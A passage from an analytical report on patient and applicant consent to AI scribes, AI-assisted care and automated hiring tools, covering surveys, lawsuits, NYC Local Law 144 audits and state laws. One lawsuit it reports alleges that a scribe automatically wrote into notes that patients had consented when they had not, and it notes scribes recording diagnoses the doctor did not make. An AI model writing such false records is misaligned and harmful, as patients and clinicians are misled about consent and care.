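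Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) agreed to the scribe's use when given basic information about it, but only 57 (55.3%) agreed when given details of its AI features, how it stored data and which companies were involved.

The paper says that these patients "consented", but its methods suggest that they were answering a survey, not making a choice in an exam room. They came from the app rather than from the visits that the researchers observed, and the questionnaire included hypothetical scenarios about consent. It is easier to refuse a paragraph on a phone than to refuse a doctor in person. As one clinician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

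The drop of 26 percentage points is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same group of patients answered both times. However, the longer description added several facts at once, so the study can't show which of them changed patients' minds.

Other answers suggest that the companies' involvement mattered a good deal to patients. Of the 103 patients, 77 said they were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe and 61 did not want the vendor to have their data, so at least 35 (77 + 61 − 103) must have said both. A scribe usually sends the conversation to a company's servers, so at least a third of the patients may have been comfortable with a tool that did something they objected to. Some of them may have objected only to the vendor keeping the data or using it for other purposes.

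The sample was young (37 on average), well educated (about four in five had a university degree) and limited to English speakers. People who join a research app may also be more relaxed than most about sharing information. It isn't clear how a more typical group of patients would have reacted to the longer description.

Patients who consent to a scribe may also withhold information. About 35% of those surveyed said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was running, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. A patient who agrees to the recording and then leaves out a drinking problem still counts as a success in the consent figures. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept a scribe for some kinds of visit and not others. That would be particularly useful in therapy, where providers are increasingly recording conversations,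 according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

Most patients in a small British survey also wanted to be asked for consent more than once. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports a survey of patients waiting at a fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered, 36 wanted the clinic to ask every time it used an AI scribe or at every visit. Only six preferred to agree once for all future visits, the closest option to blanket consent. The other 12 didn't want the clinic to use AI at all.

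Defenders of a lighter approach can point to the answers to another question in the same survey. Thirteen patients did not mind whether anyone told them about the scribe, 13 preferred not to know, and the other 28 wanted to be told. So at least eight of the 36 who wanted repeated requests had not said they wanted to be told. People filling in a form in a waiting room may not have settled views on how often a doctor should ask.

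### Refusals per 10,000 patients

Reported refusal rates vary widely. The lowest comes from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Lawrence and colleagues report that in Kaiser's own evaluation, fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when it used standard notices, such as signs or a spoken explanation. They say the evaluation covered more than 2.5 million users, but that figure counts visits, not separate people. *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (Feldheim, 2025) gives the total as 2,576,627 patient encounters with 7,260 doctors. If the rate held across all of these encounters, patients refused fewer than 12,900 times.

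Kaiser Permanente told patients about its AI scribe through a one-page handout and posters, and asked for their consent before the doctor used it, according to *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, an article from the American Medical Association (AMA). Kaiser's own *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* also says that clinicians seek the patient's approval before recording.

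The British figure is less precise. Of the 89 GPs who routinely asked, 79 said that 10% of patients or fewer declined. The other ten did not report a figure in that range, although the summary of the study by Blease and colleagues reads as though 10% were the maximum. These are also the doctors' own estimates, and a GP who sees 30 patients a day may not remember how many declined last month.

The table converts each result into refusals per 10,000 patients. For NYU Langone, it counts everyone who did not agree.

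| Setting | What patients learned | What the figure is based on | Refusals per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Standard notices, such as signs or a spoken explanation | Visits | Under 50 |
| British GPs who routinely asked | Varied by doctor | Estimates by 79 of 89 GPs | Up to 1,000 |
| NYU Langone, basic information | A brief description of the scribe | Survey answers | 1,840 |
| NYU Langone, detailed information | AI features, data storage and companies involved | Survey answers | 4,470 |

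The highest figure is about 90 times the lowest, but wording can't account for all of that difference. The Kaiser figure comes from real visits, where patients who refused had to turn down a doctor they probably liked and needed, while the NYU Langone patients had nobody to disappoint. Kaiser's total could also count the same person many times, and someone who has accepted a scribe once will probably accept it again.

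Doctors also choose which patients to ask for consent. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who were observed or interviewed. Some did not mention the scribe when they expected it to add to a patient's stress. Clinicians at NYU Langone described a "gut feeling" about which patients wouldn't like it. Suppose 50 of a doctor's 1,000 patients would refuse, and the doctor correctly guesses 40 of them and leaves the scribe off without asking. The doctor then asks the other 960 patients, and ten refuse. The recorded refusal rate is about 1%, although 5% of all the patients would have refused.

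This tact is good for the patients it spares, but it means a low refusal rate may reflect the doctor's judgement as well as the patients' approval.

Small studies of real visits fit the lower figures better. In a palliative care pilot, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, two trainee doctors obtained consent in all 21 cases where they went ahead with the scribe. If each patient had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of 21 agreements would be about 11% (0.9²¹). At the 44.7% refusal rate from the detailed NYU Langone description, it would be about four in a million. The trainees may have chosen which patients to approach, so this calculation doesn't establish the true refusal rate, but it suggests that people asked by a doctor at the bedside behave differently from people answering a detailed survey.

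Some of the agreement seems to depend on what the request leaves out, but it doesn't follow that 45% of Kaiser's patients would refuse if they knew more. A hospital could measure the effect by giving patients the short description in some weeks and the longer one in others, then counting how many refuse a real recording. If agreement fell by even a tenth as much as it did at NYU Langone, more than 260 extra patients in every 10,000 would refuse.

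### Lawsuits over recorded visits

Several groups of American patients say that nobody asked them at all. Their lawsuits all involve a scribe made by the company Abridge.

A proposed class action in San Diego alleges that Sharp HealthCare recorded patients without their knowledge after it began using its AI scribe in April 2025. De Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that the complaint also alleges the software automatically added statements to medical notes saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says he discovered the recording only by reading the notes from a July appointment. According to the lawsuit, the clinic acknowledged recording him and apologised. Sharp told de Marco it could not comment on the case.

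If the allegation about the charts is true, it also raises doubts about how carefully doctors review the notes. Doctors are supposed to read and correct a scribe's notes before those notes enter the record, and few things in a note are easier for them to check than whether they asked the patient a question ten minutes earlier. A doctor who signed a note without noticing that error could easily miss a wrong dose.

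Saucedo estimates in the complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At California's $5,000 per violation, one violation per patient would total at least $500 million. A court may never award that much, but the risk gives hospitals a strong reason to ask patients for consent before recording. Saucedo also wants the court to stop Sharp from using the tool without proper consent, and Sharp could comply by changing how it asks.

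Patients sued two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court on 8 April 2026. Hughes reports in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* that they rely on the federal wiretapping law and on California's recording and medical privacy laws. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the patients object both to the recording of their conversations and to sending them to outside systems for processing. They allege that they did not receive "clear notice" or give "meaningful, informed consent". If it turns out that they had signed a general form, they could still argue from that wording that the form was inadequate.

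*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, November 2026) reports a later class action claiming that the use of the scribe at Allegheny Health Network violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Pennsylvania, like California, generally requires the consent of all parties.

Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. Ohio generally requires only one party's consent to record, so the alleged reuse may matter more there than the recording itself. Even parents who had agreed to a scribe for their child's notes would not obviously have agreed to the use of the recordings for product development.

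These allegations are all unproven, and the hospitals may be able to show that they gave notice or obtained consent. The cases could still clarify whether a line in a treatment form is enough to permit a recording, which would affect every hospital that relies on such a line.

In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Superior Court judge in Clark County, Washington, held that patients are not entitled to the audio. According to the AMA, which filed a brief in the case, the judge considered the audio to be for administrative purposes and compared it to a doctor's handwritten notes. The trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

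Recordings are partly comparable to a doctor's handwritten jottings, which are also used to produce the record and which nobody expects to receive. But a recording can show that the note is wrong. If a patient remembers saying that she had stopped taking a drug, but the note lists it as current, playing back the visit could settle the matter. Without the audio, she has only her memory to set against a note her doctor has signed. Hospitals do have good privacy reasons to delete recordings quickly, and many patients would prefer that. Keeping the audio for a short period, during which patients could ask someone to check it, would allow errors to be found while still protecting privacy.

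### AI that advises on diagnosis, triage and messages

An AI scribe's notes can include clinical judgments the doctor didn't make. One doctor in the NYU Langone study said the scribe had recorded a diagnosis that the doctor didn't think the patient had. In Toronto, a patient mentioned heartburn in passing and the scribe listed it as the primary diagnosis. Atiku notes that NHS England considers software likely to be a medical device if it summarises a consultation, but not if it only transcribes it.

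Other systems are designed to influence care, for example by marking a suspicious spot on a scan, warning a nurse that a patient is likely to deteriorate, or drafting the doctor's reply to a question about side effects. These systems don't need to record a conversation, so the laws behind the scribe lawsuits usually don't apply to them.

Informed-consent law doesn't usually cover them either, because it concerns what a doctor proposes to do to the patient. Suppose a program marks a spot on a patient's lung and the doctor recommends a biopsy. The doctor must explain the biopsy, risks such as bleeding or a collapsed lung, and the alternative of waiting for another scan. The doctor generally doesn't have to explain how they reached that recommendation. They wouldn't normally mention a textbook or a conversation with a colleague, and the law tends to treat software the same way.

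American states differ on how much a doctor must disclose. Some require what a reasonable doctor would tell the patient, and others require what a reasonable patient would want to know. The second standard gives more support for disclosing AI, but a patient who sues still usually has to show that the missing information would have changed the decision and that the treatment injured her. If the program was wrong and the biopsy was unnecessary, she would have a better case for negligence than for lack of consent.

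In a 2020 article, the law professor Glenn Cohen concluded that existing American legal doctrine mostly does not require doctors to tell patients when AI contributed to a recommendation. He took a stricter view of AI scribes in a later article with two colleagues. According to a summary by Lawrence and colleagues, the three hold that hospitals must go beyond generic disclosure and make sure patients understand the recording, the use of their data and their right to opt out.

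In the NYU Langone survey, 63% of patients were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, 43% with it supporting treatment plans and 30% with it supporting diagnosis. The law is therefore most likely to require permission for the use that worried patients least. One reason is that a recording intrudes on patients directly and they can easily refuse it. But patients who sign a form about a scribe could reasonably assume that the hospital would also ask before using AI for something more serious.

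A hospital can't sensibly ask for consent to every use of software. Modern scanners use it to sharpen images, and laboratories use it to count cells. In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, Michelle Mello and colleagues argued that a hospital should decide whether to say nothing, give notice or ask for consent based on how much harm the tool's errors could do and whether patients could do anything useful with the information.

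A program that schedules appointments would need little or no disclosure under such a scheme. A chatbot that tells people whether to go to the emergency department would need a prominent notice, because a mistake could be fatal and the person can call a nurse instead. Cases are difficult when the risk is high and the patient can do little, as with a warning system in intensive care. An unconscious patient cannot opt out, and a family could hardly judge whether the ward would be safer without the system. The hospital has to test the system properly whether or not anyone agrees to its use.

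Scaling disclosure to risk seems better than either telling patients nothing or giving them a form for every program. Its main weakness is that the hospital judges the risk of its own tools. It could also miss what patients care about if the hospital counts only medical injuries as risks. The NYU Langone patients became less willing to consent when they learned about data storage and corporate involvement, neither of which would make a diagnosis less accurate.

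### What three states require

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health care provider uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. The provider must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message first. The law doesn't cover billing reminders or appointment notices.

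This exemption encourages providers to have someone check the message, which probably helps the patient more than a label would. But it also leaves the patient unable to tell which messages began as AI drafts. The statute doesn't set a minimum standard for the review, so a doctor who spends four seconds on each draft may qualify for the exemption and still miss errors.

Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. Patients can then ask questions or find another doctor, but the act doesn't give them a right to a diagnosis made without AI.

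Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy comes closest to rejecting blanket consent by name. It applies when a licensed professional records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with work such as preparing notes. The professional must tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must agree, and can later revoke that agreement. As under California's privacy law, accepting "general or broad terms of use" does not count as agreement. A line in a therapist's intake form would therefore not meet the requirement, even if the client had read it carefully.

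The same act bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client directly, even if the client consents. The legislature evidently thought consent was enough for AI note-taking but not for replacing the therapist. That is a reasonable division, though it denies a choice to people who can't find or afford a human therapist and would knowingly accept a program instead.

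### The five conditions in a clinic

The table compares a blanket clause with a doctor who asks before recording and with AI that advises on care in the background.

| Condition | Line in the treatment form | Doctor asks before recording | AI advising on diagnosis or triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is told | Barely | Yes | Seldom required |
| The person understands | No, if it names no system or use | Partly | Depends on the doctor's explanation |
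| The person can refuse at tolerable cost | Only by objecting to the form | Usually, despite some awkwardness | Seldom |
| The organisation treats the person differently | Only if staff act on the objection | Yes, if the doctor takes notes another way | Rarely practical |
| Many refusals or complaints alter the system | No mechanism | Only if someone counts and investigates them | Only through complaints and incident reports |

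When patients are asked before each recording, they can refuse fairly easily, and they can change their minds more easily than with most choices about AI. KFF Health News tells patients that a doctor will probably go back to typing if they decline, and that they can ask for a pause at any point. One of the Toronto doctors described a patient who agreed and then asked for the scribe to be turned off. The consent script in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island includes the words "you can say no" and a statement that refusing won't affect care.

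When a patient refuses an AI scribe, someone still has to write the notes. Atiku found that few official documents state who does this or whether the appointment gets longer. Saskatchewan's checklist is an exception, since it includes whether staff are available to take notes by hand. If the clinic has filled the doctor's schedule on the assumption that the scribe saves time, a refusal puts the doctor behind, and patients may sense that they are causing trouble.

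Understanding is harder to achieve because the doctor may not know the answers. A walk-in clinic doctor who spoke to Huang and colleagues did not feel able to answer fully when patients asked where the data went. The doctor also said that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute appointment. Explaining it before the appointment would help. Patients surveyed at UC Davis Health wanted to know about the scribe early, ideally when booking or checking in, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*. In the survey, 57% preferred to be told face to face and 45% found email acceptable.

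Even a well-prepared doctor may struggle to explain how the data will be used later. KFF Health News reports that companies may use information from a visit to improve their software without telling the patient, and that they have more freedom once they have removed identifying details. Ontario's privacy commissioner, whom Atiku quotes, warns that it may be "virtually impossible to de-identify" a voice recording. A patient who hears that the company uses only anonymous data could therefore overestimate how anonymous it is.

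Hospitals seem to make little use of patients' refusals to learn about the system. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center offered an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on one day. It reports how many clinicians used the scribe, what share of notes it helped to write and how many requests the help desk received (34), but not how many patients refused. It mentions concerns about recording only in a list of reasons why clinicians used the scribe less, and the list combines patients' and providers' concerns in one entry.

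Even a full count of refusals would be a poor measure of errors in the notes. About a third of the British GPs who used a scribe (45 of 141) found errors often or always, and 20 described errors with significant to critical implications. The GPs reported more errors when several people were in the room, the patient had a complicated history or the consultation was not in English. Patients who speak limited English may be the least able to spot a mistake in the notes and the least likely to complain about one.

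Staff and outside testers are better placed to find these problems. Kaiser examined clinicians' feedback on accuracy during a ten-week pilot before extending its system. An NHS centre in south-west England, whose tests Atiku describes, found errors in the summaries of every product it tried, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A scribe may therefore be more or less accurate in June than when a patient agreed to it in January, and someone would have to keep testing it to find out.

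Patients at UC Davis influenced how the health system uses AI without each having to refuse it. After surveying patients, the health system made in-person discussion a priority, required vendors to keep data on servers in the United States and set recordings to be deleted within ten days. These changes apply to everyone, including patients who never thought to object. Patients can still opt out or ask for corrections, and a committee reviews the AI tools.

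## Hiring: notices to applicants and the choice to avoid automated screening

A job applicant who refuses automated screening may lose any chance of the job, whereas a patient who refuses an AI scribe still sees the doctor. Many applicants never learn that software is assessing them. Such screening is common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys showing that the share of American organisations using AI for human resources work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. In an earlier survey of American, British and German executives, 88% agreed that employers screen out qualified candidates whose CVs don't match the job description exactly.

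### How Local Law 144 is meant to work

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from screening people with an automated decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. If the employer doesn't list on its website what data the tool collects, candidates can ask in writing, and the employer must answer within 30 days.

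*Null Compliance* (2024), a study based at Cornell University, explains that the law is meant to let applicants see audit results and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push those employers to choose fairer software or stop using such tools. Published results could also attract the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law.

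An audit measures how often the tool favours each group. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives an example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio":

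44% / 52% ≈ 0.84

American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In another of DCWP's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and white applicants have a ratio of 0.58. The employer would have to publish that figure under Local Law 144. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, states that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants could produce perfect ratios.

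### A right to ask for an alternative

The statute requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but the employer can refuse the request. DCWP's final rule states that employers do not have to provide an alternative process. The notice has to explain how to request one only "if available". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes the provision as a right to "opt out" of the tool.

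Other laws sometimes require the employer to grant an applicant's request to avoid automated screening. Under disability law, for example, a deaf applicant could be entitled to a different assessment if the program scores speech, but an applicant who simply distrusts the program has no such right.

An employer could add a box to its application form reading "I do not want AI to assess my application", with the warning "We may be unable to consider applicants who choose this option." Ticking the box might amount to withdrawing the application, but nothing in Local Law 144 prohibits this hypothetical wording.

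The ten-day notice period also gives applicants less time than it appears to. DCWP lets employers put the notice on a general careers page without linking it to a particular job. Once the notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool on anyone who applies, including applicants for jobs advertised later. The waiting period may therefore have ended months before an applicant hears about the vacancy.

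Many tools fall outside the law because DCWP's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies lease the same program. One ranks applicants by score alone, and the other gives the score and the CV equal weight. Only the first needs an audit and a notice, although both might use the program to reject the same person.

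### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* tested how easily applicants could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for them on the websites and job listings of 391 employers. The students had an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 13 notices and 16 audit reports, and employers supplied two more reports, bringing that total to 18.

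Some of the employers had no vacancies in the city at the time. Among the 267 that did, there were only 14 audit reports and 12 notices, so the employers that weren't recruiting there don't fully explain the low total.

The other 378 missing notices may not all be violations. An employer may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It may send its notices by email or post, which the students could not have seen because they did not submit applications. The students may also have missed the page with the notice. Less innocently, some employers may not have known about the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because each employer decides whether the law applies to its own tool and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. The researchers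 call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The study cannot show how many employers broke the law, but it is good evidence of how little the notices help applicants. When students couldn't find a notice, they had clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for it, and the average for audit reports was 19. Someone applying for 50 jobs who searched as hard as the students would spend up to 25 hours looking for documents that might not exist.

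The audit reports would not have helped most applicants much, because none explained the results well enough for them to decide whether to apply. Only three of the notices described the types of data the tool used.

### What the published audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined a larger collection of audits and found problems with the results themselves. They gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies have applicant tracking software, though much of that software may not be covered by the law.

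The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city does not appear to keep a public collection of the audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. An applicant who wanted to know whether a tool had become fairer since last year would often have had no earlier results to compare.

Missing information about applicants can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, for an impact ratio of 45% / 50% = 0.90. Another 100 men and 100 women did not state their sex, and the tool selects 50 of those men and 10 of those women. In total, it selects 300 of 600 men (50%) and 235 of 600 women (39%), so the ratio falls to 0.78. The published audit would report 0.90 and note that it left out 200 people. DCWP doesn't let auditors infer the missing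 information, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves these applicants out of the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule if the missing applicants had fared differently from the rest.

Audits can also use test data when an employer has too few past applicants to analyse. DCWP requires an explanation of where the test data came from but sets no standard for its quality. A tool that does well on invented CVs could still do badly on real ones.

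Employers may be more willing to publish good results than bad ones. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, and some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

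Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. An applicant who avoids an employer with a published ratio of 0.75 may therefore end up applying to one that had a worse ratio and didn't publish it.

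### The state's audit of the city

Complaints could in principle expose employers that publish nothing. DCWP asks complainants for details of the job, the name and type of tool, any notice they received and the violation they suspect. An applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know the tool's name. DCWP received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post.

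In a December 2025 review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. According to the vendor's post, three of the 12 calls were successful. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

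DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted their results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. The review left out employers that had published nothing, so those employers faced less scrutiny than the ones that had at least tried to comply.

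DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because most test complaints were misrouted and the department had looked only at companies with something to show. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking and staff training, and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff found.

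DCWP cited limited resources, which is a fair concern when nobody keeps a register of the employers that use these tools. But better complaint handling will help only applicants who already suspect a problem, and the recommendations DCWP declined would have done more for everyone else.

The New York City Council has since passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study and a public report on how these tools affect employees. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as possible if DCWP carried out the recommendations.

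### What disclosure does to applications

Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. People looking for work react less strongly. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that people would do the matching or told nothing about who would.

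A loss of that size gives employers a reason to make notices hard to find. If one company tells every applicant about its software and a competitor mentions it only at the foot of a web page, the competitor may get more applicants. Consistent enforcement would reduce this disadvantage, since applicants would see similar notices everywhere.

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, asked participants in an online experiment to write a job application and then decide whether to submit it under each of four arrangements, in which human evaluators, ChatGPT or a combination of the two would assess it. Evaluation by ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men, compared with human evaluation. Combining human and AI evaluation also reduced applications. People who withdraw may also misjudge their chances.

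The researchers scored every application, including those that participants chose not to submit. Women who had avoided competition in an earlier task received the strongest AI evaluations of any group but were the least likely to apply. Many would have done better by accepting the AI assessment. The experiment offered payments rather than jobs, so the size of the effect may differ in real hiring. It does show a weakness in a bare notice, because applicants learn that AI will be used but not how it would rate them.

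AI can also attract applicants. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe research by Avery and colleagues on technology jobs, in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. Women apparently expected less prejudice from software than from recruiters. An honest notice may therefore help some employers, especially those whose recruiters have a poor reputation.

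### Choosing a human or an AI interviewer

The most revealing evidence comes from an experiment that gave some applicants a real choice. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other firms, to study applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and others to an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. Applicants knew that a human recruiter would review every interview and decide whether to make an offer.

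*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes an experiment in which researchers assigned 53,660 of 67,056 eligible applications directly to a human or an AI. That leaves about 13,400 applicants with a choice, 78% of whom chose the AI.

Applicants had reason to be comfortable with the AI interviewer. Those assigned to it received offers in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human. In a survey afterwards, 3.30% of the applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of the others. This study is probably the strongest evidence for defenders of consent in hiring, since most applicants accepted the AI when they knew about it and could easily have chosen a human.

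In the group with no choice, only 5% ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so about 22% of this group would presumably have picked a human if they could. If so, around 17% of the group, or roughly three-quarters of those who preferred a human, went through with the AI interview. Some may have had only a slight preference, and others may have dropped out without giving a reason. But an employer that counted only the people who ended the interview for this reason would have concluded that 95% of applicants had no objection.

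The results may not apply to senior jobs or to an AI that makes the hiring decision itself. Jabarian also accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended, though the researchers had registered their plans in advance and the company had no role in the analysis.

Elsewhere, many more people fail to complete AI interviews. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, only about 25% of invited applicants finished an interview that took 30 to 40 minutes. Some of the others may have found another job or not had the time, so they can't all be counted as objectors. An employer might assume that they weren't interested in the job, when some would gladly have spoken to a recruiter.

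### When a choice counts against the applicant

A recruiter can also learn something about applicants from their choice of interviewer. In the PSG experiment, applicants who chose the AI had lower language and analytical scores on average than those who chose a human.

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are strong and 50 are weak. Fifteen of the strong applicants and seven of the weak ones ask for a human interviewer, and the other 78 choose the AI. Before any interview, the chance that an applicant is strong is 68% (15/22) among those who chose a human and 45% (35/78) among those who chose the AI, compared with 50% overall.

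Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. If the employer ignores applicants' choices, applicants gain because each can pick the interview that suits them, but the employer makes more hiring mistakes. If the employer quietly uses the choices as evidence, it hires more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment. They remain worse off even when everyone knows the employer is doing this.

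The effect could easily be the opposite in another workplace. A software company might suspect that people who avoid its AI interview are bad with technology or hiding something. Either way, an opt-out protects applicants only if the people judging them don't know who used it, or at least aren't allowed to take it into account. Telling applicants that "your choice will not affect your application" does little to protect them if the recruiter can see what they chose.

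### What applicants value

Wang and colleagues compared an opt-out with other protections in an experiment with 1,919 American jobseekers. Each participant chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants and which protections they offered. The table shows how much each feature increased the chance that participants chose a system.

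| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
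| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Participants valued the opt-out, but less than half as much as having a human decide for everyone. They also valued it about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they saw it only as a way to escape mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Some people seem to want an opt-out as a matter of respect, which supports the view that consent has value beyond preventing errors.

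No job was at stake in these choices, and the descriptions did not say how accurate the human alternative was. Still, regulators who relied on applicants' preferences alone might drop bias audits, the only item in the table designed to detect unfairness between groups.

### Illinois and consent to video analysis

Illinois requires applicants' consent in one situation, when an employer wants to use AI to analyse their recorded video interviews. Under a law in force since 2020, the employer must tell applicants about the AI before the interview and explain how it works and what general characteristics it uses. The employer may not use AI to evaluate an applicant who has not agreed. If an applicant asks the employer to delete the video, it must do so within 30 days.

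The act does not require the employer to offer another kind of interview to an applicant who refuses AI analysis. Suppose 500 people submit ten-minute videos and software picks 50 for a recruiter to watch. Watching the video of someone who refused the analysis would take the recruiter another ten minutes, and the recruiter already has 50 promising candidates. The employer can leave that video unwatched and still comply with the ban on analyzing it with AI.

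An applicant's consent to an AI interview may be valid, but it adds little oversight. Some would call it a free choice because employers set many conditions that applicants dislike, such as tests and background checks, and nobody is owed a particular job. An employer that insists on an AI interview is withholding an opportunity, which differs from threatening to take away something the applicant already has. But if most employers in a field use similar software, refusing it means leaving the field. Those who refuse will mostly be people with other offers, while someone whose savings are running out will agree to a system they believe is unfair.

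The Illinois law also includes a check that could benefit applicants even if none of them refuse AI analysis. Employers that rely solely on that analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who advance and those who don't, and a state department examines the data for signs of bias.

Since January 2026, Illinois has had a much broader rule that does not require consent. Amendments to the state's Human Rights Act make it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in covered employment decisions, or to fail to give notice of AI use. Washington Legal Foundation explains that the ban on discrimination covers using postal codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics such as race. The duty to give notice also applies to AI features in ordinary office software.

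Under the statute, the state's Department of Human Rights decides when employers must give notice and what the notice must say. Its draft rules would require much more than "AI is used", but as of 16 June 2026 the department had postponed them. Employers must therefore tell people about AI without settled rules on what to tell them, though the ban on discriminatory effects is more settled.

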